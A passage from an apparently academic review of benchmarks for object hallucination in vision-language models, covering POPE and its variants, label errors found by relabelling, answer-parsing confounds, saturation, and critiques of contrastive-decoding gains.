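| Can you see a … in the image? | 67.58 | Create a short textual summary | 11.60 |
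| Mean and standard deviation | 67.43 ± 0.78 | | 13.88 ± 3.22 |

LLaVA was the wrong model for this test, so the experiment is very weak evidence that POPE is more stable than CHAIR, even though POPE looks about four times as stable on these numbers. LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of questions under the standard wording, and all four of its F1 scores lie within two points of the 66.67 that a constant "yes" would get. A model that answers "yes" regardless of the picture will also do so regardless of the wording, so its F1 could hardly change. The standard deviation of its scores (0.78) is as large as their average distance from that baseline (0.76). InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-4, whose answers varied, would have made a fairer test. The stability claim may still be true, but the rewording test by Yan and colleagues, described earlier, is evidence against it.

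### Reading the answer off the model

POPE's scores also depend on how the testing program decides whether the model has said "yes". Li and colleagues search the reply for the word and acknowledge that models sometimes say neither "yes" nor "no". Other testers instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its first token.

Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, found that this shortcut can fail badly. LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary has eight tokens for the two answers, because "yes" and "no" can each be capitalised or not, and preceded by a space or not. Over all 9,000 POPE questions, the 7-billion-parameter version always began its answer with a capitalised word preceded by a space. One rule compares only the two lower-case tokens without a space, neither of which the model ever used to begin an answer. A better rule takes the highest-scoring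 of all eight tokens.

On the adversarial split, the same model answers gave an F1 of 76.08 under the two-token rule and 82.21 under the eight-token rule. The model had answered "no" 1,644 times, but the two-token rule read 924 of these answers as "yes". Of those, 660 were correct rejections that became false positives, and the other 264 were missed objects that were wrongly counted as found. The misreadings raised the yes rate from 45.2% to 76.0%, making a model that leaned slightly towards "no" appear strongly biased towards "yes". The F1 gap was smaller on the popular split (5.4 points) and smallest on the random split (3.2 points).

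Six papers that propose ways to reduce hallucination report adversarial F1 scores for unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B ranging from 73.54 to 82.07. Five claim an improvement smaller than the 6.13 points that came from changing the rule alone, and none states which rule it used. Jayakumar and Thilak do not accuse any of these papers of an error. The papers' scores may well come from searching the text for the word, and the audit used a compressed copy of the model (4 bits per weight), which could also shift the score. Still, readers can't tell how much of the 8.5-point spread comes from the testing set-up.

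The audit also covered four other models. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral have different vocabularies from LLaVA-1.5, and with LLaVA-1.5's token numbers, the eight-token rule gave both an F1 of zero and the two-token rule gave both about 66.7. On InstructBLIP, searching the decoded text produced exactly 66.67 on every split because the text did not begin with the answer, while a rule built from the model's own vocabulary gave 81.83 to 88.15. An F1 of 66.7 can therefore come from a model that always answers "yes" or from a broken script, and telling which requires checking the individual answers. The 2023 result for mPLUG-Owl, at least, seems to be real, because a later test by another group, described below, found that the model answered "yes" to 92% to 93% of questions about objects.

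### Labels from a segmentation tool

Annotating MSCOCO took a great deal of human work, and most image collections have no comparable annotations. Li and colleagues therefore tried a version of POPE in which SEEM, a program that divides an image into labelled regions, supplies the list of objects. Scores on the adversarial split of the same MSCOCO test were lower with this version.

| Model | F1, human labels | F1, SEEM labels | Accuracy, SEEM labels | Yes rate, SEEM labels |
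|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 78.45 | 71.96 | 62.53 | 83.60 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 71.37 | 62.70 | 61.93 | 52.07 |
| LLaVA | 66.98 | 66.38 | 49.77 | 99.43 |

Li and colleagues attribute the drop to SEEM's finer segmentation of the image, which makes the questions harder. SEEM's mistakes would also lower the scores, since a question about an object it overlooks can have the wrong label.

The POPE paper treats the models' mostly stable ranking as a sign of reliability. In this split, though, MiniGPT-4 falls below LLaVA on F1, POPE's main metric. MiniGPT-4 correctly rejected about 60% of the absent objects, while LLaVA rejected five out of 1,500. MiniGPT-4's accuracy was 12 points higher, but its F1 was lower than a constant "yes" would have scored. Ranking the two models by F1 therefore favors LLaVA, even though it answers "yes" to nearly every question.

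The tool allowed Li and colleagues to build POPE on two further collections, A-OKVQA and GQA. They also tested BLIP on these collections, an older and smaller model fine-tuned to answer questions about images. BLIP reached F1 scores of 83.55 and 83.41 on the adversarial splits, about ten points above InstructBLIP, the best of the three larger models they tried. The limits of the technology at the time therefore don't explain why the 2023 models invented objects.

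### NOPE: questions that assume the object is there

POPE's yes-or-no format makes "no" an explicit option, but people often ask questions that assume an object is present, such as "Where is the spoon in the picture?" If there is no spoon, the right reply is "nowhere", and a model that answers "on the table" has invented one. Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from such questions in *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. The correct answer is always a word such as "none", "nobody", "nowhere" or "zero". Only about 0.4% of the questions in existing collections of questions about images had such an answer, so models had rarely had to give one.

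Lovenia and colleagues first had ChatGPT write questions directly from image captions, but human reviewers accepted only about half. Some of the rejected questions asked about objects that were in the picture, and others named no object. In a second method, ChatGPT listed objects that the caption did not mention, a program inserted each into a human-written question template, and ChatGPT rephrased the result. This method produced the 29,500 questions of NOPE, and reviewers accepted about 92% of a sample of 150. The remaining 8% or so are a source of error that the scores don't correct for.

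A model that always replied "none" would get full marks on these questions, so the evaluation adds a roughly equal number of ordinary questions with other answers. Lovenia and colleagues count a wrong answer to an ordinary question as incorrect but not as a hallucination. Of the ten models they tested, GIT scored highest on both kinds, with 41.0% on ordinary questions and 9.5% on negative ones, where the answer had to match the label exactly. InstructBLIP scored 40.6% and 8.0%. When any of the accepted negative words counted, their scores on negative questions rose to 17.9% and 17.7%.

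The scoring is too strict, which makes it hard to judge how bad these results are. Lovenia and colleagues point out that "There is no spoon in the picture" gets zero when the label is "nowhere", although it is a correct and probably better answer. Models that reply in sentences lose the most from this. OpenFlamingo's score of 0.02% on negative questions may reflect its style of answering as much as its hallucinations. For the same reason, the results don't show that InstructBLIP invents an object 82% of the time.

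Comparisons within NOPE are more informative, since the same scoring applies throughout. PromptCap was twice as accurate as ALBEF on ordinary questions (32.7% against 16.3%) but much less accurate on negative ones (1.0% against 5.0%), so being better at answering questions about pictures in general did not make it better at the negative ones. Models fine-tuned to answer questions about pictures made more errors when the absent object was closely related to the scene, which agrees with the fall in scores on POPE's adversarial split. They also did worse on questions about colour, location or the identity of an object than on questions asking "how many" or "who". Lovenia and colleagues attribute this to the narrower range of likely answers to the last two, usually a small number or a word like "man".

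### H-POPE: questions about colour, material and shape

Pham and Schott (2024), in *H-POPE*, extend the yes-or-no format to object attributes, which Li and colleagues had left for later. They first ask whether an object is in the image. For objects that are there, they then ask about colour, material or shape, again with equal numbers of true and false attributes. Each image gets two questions about objects and four about attributes, and most settings use 994 images.

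False attributes come from the same random, popular and adversarial sampling as absent objects. Pham and Schott add a fourth method, which borrows an attribute from something else in the picture. For example, if a photograph shows a road sign beside a green tree, the question is whether the sign is green. A model that detects green in the picture but does not link it to the tree will say "yes".

The results below are for random sampling, in percent.

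| Model | Accuracy, objects | Accuracy, attributes | F1, objects | F1, attributes | Yes rate, objects | Yes rate, attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 85.83 | 72.22 | 86.51 | 67.95 | 55 | 37 |
| LLaVA | 80.85 | 66.62 | 82.84 | 66.85 | 62 | 51 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.81 | 57.21 | 67.16 | 55.08 | 93 | 45 |

InstructBLIP and LLaVA were about 14 points less accurate on attributes than on objects. So a model that correctly reports a car may still get its colour wrong, an error POPE does not measure.

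All three models leaned towards "yes" on questions about objects, but on questions about attributes two of them leaned towards "no" and LLaVA was about even. The models' tendency to say "yes" in the 2023 results therefore depends on what the question is about. The difference is clearest for mPLUG-Owl, which answered "yes" to 93% of object questions and 45% of attribute questions. Its accuracy was slightly higher on attribute questions, but its F1 was 12 points lower.

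Pham and Schott report that borrowed attributes were the hardest setting for every model. Their overall accuracy figures support this only for InstructBLIP, which fell from 76.76% with random sampling to 67.48% with borrowed attributes. LLaVA was marginally less accurate with ordinary adversarial sampling than with borrowed attributes, and mPLUG-Owl's accuracy was nearly the same in every setting except the popular one, where it was higher.

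Attributes are also harder to label than objects. In one example, a model denied that a fence was made of iron, saying it was metal, and then agreed that it was metal. The label for iron was "yes", so the first answer counted as an error, though it is a different kind of error from reporting a fence that isn't there.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use POPE routinely, and newer models do better than those of 2023, although the size of the improvement depends on who ran the test. The most comparable figures are for the adversarial split. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* gives Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from 2024, an F1 of 84.57. *SHIELD* (2025) independently tested the same model and got 84.5, which suggests that careful set-ups can agree. It also reports 85.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 85.8 for Qwen3-VL-8B, a gain of little more than one point over two generations.

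POPE scores from other sources agree less well. *InternVL3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, gives scores between 89.6 and 91.1 for all seven sizes, from 1 billion to 78 billion parameters. It lists GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, at 86.9, below the smallest InternVL3. *DEEPO* (2026), which proposes a training method against hallucination, reports much lower scores for some of the same open models. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) reports higher ones, with accuracies of 94% to 98% for seven open models. The table compares three models that appear in more than one of these sources.

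| Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 82.1 (*DEEPO*) | 90.6 (*InternVL3*) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 88.3, accuracy on the random split (Jayakumar and Thilak) | 94, accuracy (Lan and colleagues) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.2, accuracy on the adversarial split (*SHIELD*) | 97, accuracy (Lan and colleagues) |

Differences between splits may explain part of the gap for Qwen3-VL, but they can't explain the gap for LLaVA-1.5, because its lower figure comes from the easiest split. For InternVL2.5, the two sources differ by 8.5 points, which is more than the gain from the method that *DEEPO* proposes. That method raises the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 4.5 points, from 81.3 to 85.8. The gain may be real, because both scores come from the same set-up, but comparing the improved model with a figure from another paper could easily lead to the opposite conclusion.

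The name POPE also causes confusion because it now covers several tests. In *ESC* (2026), it means the 9,000 questions on MSCOCO images. In *Mask What Matters* (2026), it means 27,000 questions on images from MSCOCO, A-OKVQA and GQA, with corrected labels for the MSCOCO part. *Intervene-All-Paths* (2025) turns POPE into a multiple-choice test by pairing each object with three others that have the opposite label. Always answering "yes" doesn't help in this version, and random guessing is right only a quarter of the time.

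Three of the first five models answered "yes" to every question, but none of the newer models in these comparisons does. The newer models' scores also depend on the image. When Lan and colleagues asked the same questions without the images, the accuracy of all seven models fell to between 50% and 57%.

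## Tests of the object benchmarks: labels, difficulty and answer bias

A POPE score measures agreement with MSCOCO labels, which annotators produced for other purposes. A few bad labels hardly mattered when models got a third of the adversarial questions wrong, but many models now score around 90, so bad labels can account for much of the remaining error.

### Relabelling POPE's images

In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked the labels for all 500 POPE images. Two people agreed on a new label for each question: "yes" if the object is visible, "no" if it isn't, and "ambiguous" if the answer is unclear or depends on how one defines the object. The three splits have the same "yes" questions, so they share one row for these in the table. All figures are percentages.

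| POPE's label | Split | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All | 76.9 | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| No | Random | 98.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| No | Popular | 93.0 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| No | Adversarial | 90.5 | 2.2 | 7.3 |
| No | All | 94.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels involve a similar or related object. Annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle, a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, and parsley as broccoli. Wrong "no" labels usually involve objects that are small or partly hidden, such as a person behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. These errors are more common in the popular and adversarial splits, because the questions there are about objects that are likely to be in the scene. The ambiguous cases include whether a teddy bear counts as a "bear" and whether an airport vehicle counts as a "car". MSCOCO's annotators labelled these inconsistently.

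Only two people labelled the images for *RePOPE*, and another pair might have judged some of them differently, especially the ambiguous cases. But a separate check gave a similar result. Reviewers working with Yan and colleagues judged 84% of a sample of POPE's items to be valid, which leaves 16% with some defect. In *RePOPE*, 14.5% of all POPE's questions had wrong or ambiguous labels.

### How the corrections changed the ranking

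Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 open models on the original and corrected versions. The table gives averages over the three splits for five of the models. The corrected splits average about 1,180 "yes" and 1,549 "no" questions, instead of 1,500 of each.

| Model | Original F1 (rank) | False positives | Missed objects | Corrected F1 (rank) | False positives | Missed objects |
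|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1 (1) | 216.7 | 98 | 91.3 (10) | 214.7 | 12 |
| Ovis2-8B | 90.0 (2) | 76.0 | 210 | 94.1 (3) | 77.3 | 63.7 |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9 (3) | 86.0 | 206 | 94.2 (1) | 84.0 | 56 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7 (12) | 64.0 | 254 | 94.1 (2) | 60.0 | 78.3 |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 88.8 (11) | 310.7 | 61 | 88.2 (17) | 318.7 | 2.7 |

On the original labels, InternVL2.5-26B and Ovis2-8B have nearly the same F1, but InternVL2.5-26B wrongly confirmed 14.4% of the absent objects and Ovis2-8B only 5.1%. The F1 scores are close because InternVL2.5-26B also confirmed more of the objects labelled as present (1,402 against 1,290), which offset its false positives. Ovis2-8B is therefore a much better choice for anyone who needs a model that rarely invents objects.

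The number of objects that Ovis2-8B seemed to miss fell from 210 to about 64 after relabelling, so at least two-thirds of the original misses were on questions with a wrong or ambiguous label. POPE had counted the model's "no" answers to these questions as errors, although they were correct or at least defensible. InternVL2.5-26B had answered "yes" to more of these questions, so it had less to gain from the correction. It dropped from first to tenth although its F1 rose slightly.

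The correction also changes the baselines. Only 43% of the remaining questions have the answer "yes", so a model that always says "yes" gets an F1 of about 60.4 instead of 66.7, and the target yes rate falls from 50% to 43%. Ovis2-8B almost matches this target on the corrected set, with a yes rate of 43.8%. Its yes rate of 45.5% on the original questions looked like a slight lean towards "no".

### Saturation

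A benchmark is saturated when most models score so close to the maximum that the remaining differences mean little. POPE's random split is probably saturated. InternVL2.5-78B wrongly confirmed only 12 of the split's 1,500 absent objects, so a handful of bad labels could distort the count.

After relabelling, false positives on this split roughly doubled for most models. Nearly all of the new ones come from questions whose label the relabellers changed from "yes" to "no". InternVL2.5-26B went from 60 false positives to 111, so it must have answered "yes" to at least 51 (about 36%) of the roughly 140 changed questions. Its false positive rate on the randomly chosen absent objects had been 4%. The higher rate makes sense because an object that misled a human annotator is a much harder test than a random one.

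Wrong labels also limit the accuracy a model can reach by answering correctly. About 6% of all labels on the popular split are wrong by the standard of *RePOPE*, so a model that answered every question correctly would score at most 94%, and only if every ambiguous label matched its answer. If half of the ambiguous labels matched, it would score 89.5%. The accuracies of 94% to 98% that Lan and colleagues reported for seven models are hard to explain unless they used different questions or the models had learned to reproduce some of the annotators' mistakes.

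Neuhaus and Hein note that many models still get more than 90% of both kinds of question right with the corrected labels, so they recommend adding a test with more difficult absent objects.

### Searching for images that fool models

The test they recommend is DASH-B, which comes from a program that searches the web for photographs in which a model sees something that isn't there. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, ran the program on 380 kinds of object. For each, it works as follows:

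1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might lead a vision-language model to report the object, without mentioning the object itself.
2. In the simpler version, these descriptions serve as search queries. In the other, an image generator draws each scene, and the program adjusts the picture until the vision-language model says "yes" and a separate object detector finds nothing.
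3. The program retrieves similar photographs from a web-scale collection and keeps those that also get a "yes" from the model and nothing from the detector.
4. It looks for close relatives of each successful photograph, tests those too, and groups the successes into clusters.

To adjust the picture in the second step, the program minimises

−log p("yes" | picture) − log(1 − p(object detected | picture)).

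The first term is small when the model is confident that the object is there. The second keeps the program from simply drawing the object.

For three models, the search found more than 950,000 photographs in over 19,000 clusters. Some of the mistakes follow familiar associations, such as reporting a water cannon on a fireboat. Others would be hard to guess, such as PaliGemma reporting leopards in photographs of beads and a version of LLaVA-NeXT reporting dams in pictures of cartoon frogs.

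Because the detector can miss objects, Augustin and colleagues checked 3,800 of PaliGemma's photographs by hand. The object was present in 5.2% of them, and 7.8% were ambiguous. They then checked the 137 POPE questions that PaliGemma had answered "yes" but that were labelled "no", which count as hallucinations on the benchmark. PaliGemma's answer was correct for 25.5% of these questions, and another 22.6% were ambiguous.

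Labelling errors make up a large share of PaliGemma's recorded hallucinations on POPE, even though only 1.7% of the benchmark's "no" labels are wrong. PaliGemma answers "yes" for only about 3% of the objects labelled absent, and the wrong labels are concentrated among those answers. The share of labelling errors is larger for models that invent fewer objects.

### DASH-B

For DASH-B, Augustin and colleagues took photographs in which both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL had wrongly reported an object. Two people confirmed that the object was absent, which left 1,341 photographs covering 70 kinds of object. The researchers added about as many photographs that do contain the objects, then tested four models that had not been used to select the photographs. The results are given as percentages.

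| Model | False positive rate, POPE | False positive rate, DASH-B | Accuracy, DASH-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 2.7 | 59.1 | 68.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 4.2 | 39.9 | 75.1 |
| Ovis2-8B | 5.1 | 55.2 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.3 | 23.3 | 86.3 |

PaliGemma2-3B has the lowest false positive rate on POPE and the highest on DASH-B, while GPT-4o-mini has the highest on POPE and the lowest on DASH-B. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and GPT-4o-mini gave a valid reply for only 77.5% of POPE's images, so its POPE figure is less certain. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a model with a low error rate on POPE will also make few errors on more misleading pictures.

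The images are in DASH-B because two other models had already wrongly reported an object in them, so PaliGemma2-3B's false positive rate of 59.1% is not its rate on everyday photographs. Suppose that a model wrongly reports a sausage in 1,000 out of a million photographs, an error rate of 0.1%. If a search collects 800 of those photographs and a tester adds 200 others that the model gets right, the same model's error rate on the resulting test is 80%.

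Selection also affects comparisons between models. Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL get every negative question on DASH-B wrong by construction, and models that share components with them may make some of the same mistakes. Augustin and colleagues took photographs that had caused errors in one model, tested them on other models, and found large differences in error rates. On average, a model with the CLIP image encoder was wrong on 60% of these photographs, and the same model with the SigLIP encoder was wrong on 43%. The size of the language model mattered little, with error rates of 19% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL and 18% for the 72-billion version.

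POPE's error rates also depend on which questions it includes. Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *THRONE* that POPE tests only three absent objects per image and so misses most of a model's opportunities to hallucinate. On the random split, InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" for 93.5% of present objects and 4% of absent ones, for a precision of 95.9%. If the model were asked about all 80 classes for an image containing five of them, the same rates would give about 4.7 correct "yes" answers and three wrong ones, a precision of 61%.

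### Improvements that come from saying "yes" more often

Because POPE is cheap and familiar, researchers often use it to show that a new method reduces hallucination. A popular family of such methods is contrastive decoding, which runs the model twice, once on the normal input and once on an input meant to encourage hallucination, such as a picture covered in noise. It then combines the scores that the two runs give each possible next token:

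new score = (1 + α) × normal score − α × score on the altered input,

where α sets the strength of the correction. The idea is that a model that can barely see the picture will rely on its prior, so subtracting its scores should remove the prior's influence.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B with POPE questions about images from MSCOCO and GQA. The table compares greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, with two contrastive methods. VCD adds noise to the image, and SID keeps only the least informative parts of it. All figures are percentages.

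| Measure | Greedy | VCD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, MSCOCO random split | 87.1 | 88.6 | 87.9 |
| Yes rate, MSCOCO random split | 39.2 | 46.4 | 42.3 |
| Accuracy, GQA adversarial split | 80.9 | 78.0 | 79.9 |
| Yes rate, GQA adversarial split | 54.0 | 63.3 | 57.8 |

Both methods raised the yes rate on both sets of questions. This helped on MSCOCO, where the model had answered "no" too often relative to POPE's labels, but hurt on GQA, where it had already answered "yes" too often.

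Given a noisy picture, the model mostly said "no", with a yes rate of 28.2% on MSCOCO, which was not the intended effect. Subtracting the noisy-picture scores therefore pushes the combined answer towards "yes". Suppose α = 1 and the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is −0.5 on the normal picture and −2 on the noisy one. The combined difference is 2 × (−0.5) − (−2) = +1, so the answer changes from "no" to "yes" whether or not the object is there.

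Yin and colleagues then built two sham methods that could not plausibly reduce hallucination. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the question, and the other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. On the same MSCOCO questions, the first raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy to 87.6% and the second raised it to 89.6%, higher than with VCD. A gain of this size on POPE therefore does not show that a method has improved the model's visual perception.

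Captions give more direct evidence against the two methods. With greedy decoding, 21.6% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions contained an invented object, as measured by CHAIR. VCD raised this to 25.4% and SID to 24.9%.

### Improvements that come from less random answers

Some papers sample the model's next token in proportion to its probability, which is an odd choice for a yes-or-no test. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly gives "no" a probability of 91.2% when asked about a mobile phone that isn't there, but sampling still produces "yes" 8.8% of the time. Contrastive methods usually include a rule that discards any token far less probable than the most probable one. In this case the rule removes "yes", so the model always answers correctly.

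Yin and colleagues applied this rule alone, without contrasting two inputs, to three models on GQA. Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.6 points, compared with 1.3 to 2.8 points for the full VCD method. On average, the rule accounts for about 70% of VCD's gain, so their claim that it accounts for nearly all of the gain is overstated. Some of the rest may come from the higher yes rate.

If a sham method scores as well as a real one, that doesn't show that the real one does nothing. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether the real one has an effect more directly in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. For questions a model had answered "yes", they checked whether the correction pushed hallucinated answers away from "yes" more than correct ones. Their measure is the probability that this happens in a randomly chosen pair of one hallucinated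 and one correct answer, so 0.5 is chance.

VCD scored 0.523, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. SID scored 0.691, and a third method, which adds a misleading instruction, scored 0.639. Bendre and colleagues conclude that the correction is unrelated to hallucination, but this is true only of VCD. SID distinguishes hallucinated answers from correct ones to some degree. Its problem is that the correction made "yes" more likely on average even for the hallucinated answers, though by less than for the correct ones.

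When the same study replaced the correction with random noise of similar size during captioning, CHAIR scores stayed the same or improved. As on POPE, most of the contrastive methods' improvement on captions came from making the choice of tokens less random.

Yin and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a method to reduce hallucination report how many correct answers it makes wrong. If, as *RePOPE* reports, only 43% of the clear questions have "yes" as their true answer, a method that brings a model's yes rate closer to 50% may be moving it away from the true rate even as the model's POPE score rises.

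### Training on POPE-style questions

A developer can also raise a POPE score by training on similar questions. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, generated about 160,000 question-and-answer pairs from MSCOCO images, using POPE's format and the same 80 classes. They wanted to test a new training objective that ties each part of an image to the word for the object it shows. The table gives percent accuracy on POPE's popular split.

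| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.23 | 86.77 |
| POPE-style questions | 90.03 | 90.50 |
| POPE-style questions, new objective | 92.40 | 93.87 |
| RefCOCO | not reported | 86.30 |
| RefCOCO, new objective | not reported | 87.90 |

Ordinary training on POPE-style questions raised both models' accuracy by almost four points, over half of the total improvement. With the new objective, Qwen2.5-VL gained 7.1 points over the untrained model after training on POPE-style questions, but only 1.1 points after training on RefCOCO. RefCOCO also uses MSCOCO images, but its task is to find the object that a phrase describes.

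The new objective seems to help, because it beat ordinary training on the same data in all three comparisons. But the accuracy of 93.87% is just below the 94% limit for a model that gives only correct answers. To score that high without repeating any of the annotators' errors, Qwen2.5-VL would have to match nearly every ambiguous label. The simpler explanation is that it learned some of the annotators' habits from MSCOCO's training labels, such as when to call a teddy bear a bear. This would raise its POPE score without reducing hallucination.

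Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on harder photographs from their search, leaving out those in DASH-B. Accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.0% on DASH-B and from 93.2% to 95.4% on AMBER's existence questions. It fell slightly on POPE, from 87.2% to 86.4%, so testing on POPE alone would have missed the improvement.

PaliGemma's developers had also trained it on questions like "Is a leopard in the image?", while Augustin and colleagues had searched for photographs using "Can you see a leopard in this image?" When they tried eleven wordings on those photographs, PaliGemma wrongly said "yes" 71.6% of the time on average, but only 31% of the time with the wording from its training. Some drop is expected because they had selected the images using a different question, but a drop this large suggests that the model had learned to avoid false "yes" answers mainly for the wording used in training.

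### Repeating and rewording the tests

Yan and colleagues ran their reliability and validity checks on 20 versions of nine open models. The table gives the share of valid items as a percentage and the other results as correlations. The MMHal and GAVIE benchmarks use a language model to grade answers to open-ended questions about images.

| Benchmark | Format | Repeated | Reworded | Valid items | Human agreement |
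|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes or no | 0.9996 | 0.3563 | 84% | 0.9634 |
| AMBER | Yes or no | 0.9986 | 0.3636 | 90% | 0.9321 |
| AMBER | Captions | 0.9378 | 0.5333 | 74% | 0.8774 |
| OpenCHAIR | Captions | 0.9896 | 0.5510 | 76% | 0.6818 |
| MMHal | Free answers | 0.8829 | 0.8833 | 79% | 0.7518 |
| GAVIE | Free answers | 0.9091 | 0.9136 | 88% | 0.7938 |

POPE is the most repeatable benchmark in the table but the least stable when its questions are reworded. For example, rewording reduced Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy from 79.1% to 50% and its yes rate from 32.5% to 2.1%. Otter's yes rate stayed at about 80%, but its accuracy fell from 66.1% to 46.1%.

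However, the comparison between formats isn't quite fair, because Yan and colleagues negated the yes-or-no questions but only used synonyms for captions and open questions, a much milder change. Negation is also confusing in itself. Many people asked "Is there no dog in the picture?" would say "no" to mean that there isn't one, and a scorer would mark that as wrong. The correlation of 0.36 therefore reflects both a habit of giving one answer and trouble understanding negation, and POPE's correlation would probably be higher with a milder change of wording.

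The wording test on DASH's photographs is closer to such a milder change. Across the eleven questions, the yes rates of two LLaVA-NeXT models had a standard deviation of about seven points. That is much less variation than a correlation of 0.36 might suggest, but it is still larger than the gap between many models on POPE.

POPE's high agreement with human judges shows only that searching a response for "yes" or "no" is a good way to tell whether the model answered the question correctly. Yan and colleagues also found models that gave the right answer and then added an explanation with invented details, which POPE's scoring ignores. Their own benchmark of 4,000 open questions counts such additions. On it, GLM-4V-9B gave a wrong main answer 32.1% of the time, and 42.2% of its responses had either a wrong main answer or a false statement elsewhere.

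### Whether yes-or-no answers predict captions

Most people don't question a model about one object at a time, so a POPE score is more useful if it also predicts what the model will write in a description. Li and colleagues tested this when they introduced POPE. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445, of which five appeared. InstructBLIP answered "yes" for all 664 objects mentioned in its captions, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of 1,034.

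The counts for denied objects are weaker evidence than they look. InstructBLIP's captions in the CHAIR tests were only about eight words long, enough for perhaps two objects, so almost any object a tester picks will be missing from them. The two counts for MiniGPT-4 are also hard to reconcile. The model failed to confirm 73 of the objects it had mentioned, yet only five denied objects appeared in its captions. The counts may cover different sets of questions, or the model may sometimes have answered neither "yes" nor "no".

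Kaul and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They ask models to "Describe this image in detail" and find that models that hallucinate less in yes-or-no answers don't hallucinate less in their descriptions, and often hallucinate more. In one of their examples, a model correctly answers that a picture of a fruit stall doesn't contain an apple or an orange, but then describes apples on the left and oranges in the middle.

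THRONE uses language models to read each description without seeing the image and judge, for each MSCOCO class, whether the description implies that the object is there. Several models answer several versions of the question, and THRONE excludes any case in which the answers don't all agree. This avoids some of CHAIR's mistakes, such as counting "an inviting sight for shoppers" as a claim that there are people in the picture. In a comparison with human judgements, THRONE made half as many errors as CHAIR.

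For its main score, THRONE replaces F1 with a version that gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall).

This formula would give InternVL2.5-26B about 88.3 and Ovis2-8B about 92.7 on the original POPE results, where the two models nearly tied on F1.

The two findings are compatible because Li and colleagues compared a model's answers with its own captions, while Kaul and colleagues compared models with one another. Suppose a tester asks two models about the same ten absent objects. The first says "yes" to six but mentions only one of them in its caption. The second says "yes" to three and mentions all three. Neither mentions an object that it has denied, so both are consistent by Li and colleagues' test. But the first model invents more objects than the second when questioned and fewer when describing the picture.

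Length matters here too, as it did for CHAIR, because POPE's questions don't measure how often a model invents objects in a long description. A model writing a long paragraph about a fruit stall may add apples because fruit stalls often have them, even though it would say "no" if asked directly whether there are apples in the image. The 2023 check could hardly have detected this in InstructBLIP, whose captions were only a few words long.

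Agreement within one model is therefore poor evidence that POPE can rank models by how often they invent objects in descriptions. The contrastive method VCD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE's random split but added invented objects to its captions. However, reducing one kind of error doesn't have to increase the other. Kaul and colleagues also changed the data used to train models on visual instructions, which greatly reduced hallucinations in descriptions and left yes-or-no performance the same or better.

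## Images that contradict what a model expects

When a vision-language model correctly says that a dog in a photograph has four legs, it may not have counted them, because it could have relied on its prior that dogs usually have four legs. POPE's adversarial questions address this by asking about objects that are likely to appear in an image but are absent. Other researchers keep the question and alter the image so that the correct answer differs from the one the prior suggests.

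### A dog with five legs

An experimenter takes a picture of a dog, adds a fifth leg with an image editor, and asks a model the same question about both versions: "How many legs does this animal have?" The two answers together are more informative than either alone.

| Original picture | Altered picture | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Four | Five | The model used the image |
| Four | Four | The model followed its prior or missed the extra leg |
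| Four | Six | The model did not just follow its prior, but it miscounted |
| Five | Five | The model is wrong about an ordinary dog, so its second answer may be luck |
| Four | "Four, though the picture seems to show a fifth" | The model saw the leg, and the grader must decide whether the question was about the dog or the picture |

When a model answers "four" for both the normal picture and the one with a fifth leg, researchers usually attribute the error to the model's prior, but a model with poor vision would give the same answers. Two more pictures can help separate these explanations. If the experimenter removes a leg from the normal picture and the model still answers "four", it can't merely have overlooked a leg. If the model can count five plain rectangles but not five legs, the error probably doesn't come from an inability to count.

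### Scoring by pair

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has 1,129 yes-or-no questions built on this principle. Its 346 images include maps, charts and optical illusions, and people edited 181 of them by hand. One edit swaps Delaware and Arizona on a map, which changes the correct answer to a question about which state is farthest north. Another 178 questions come with no image, and for these the scoring accepts "uncertain" as an answer.

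The benchmark reports accuracy in several ways, of which two matter most here:

Question accuracy = correct answers / all answers

Pair accuracy = questions answered correctly for every version of the image / all distinct questions

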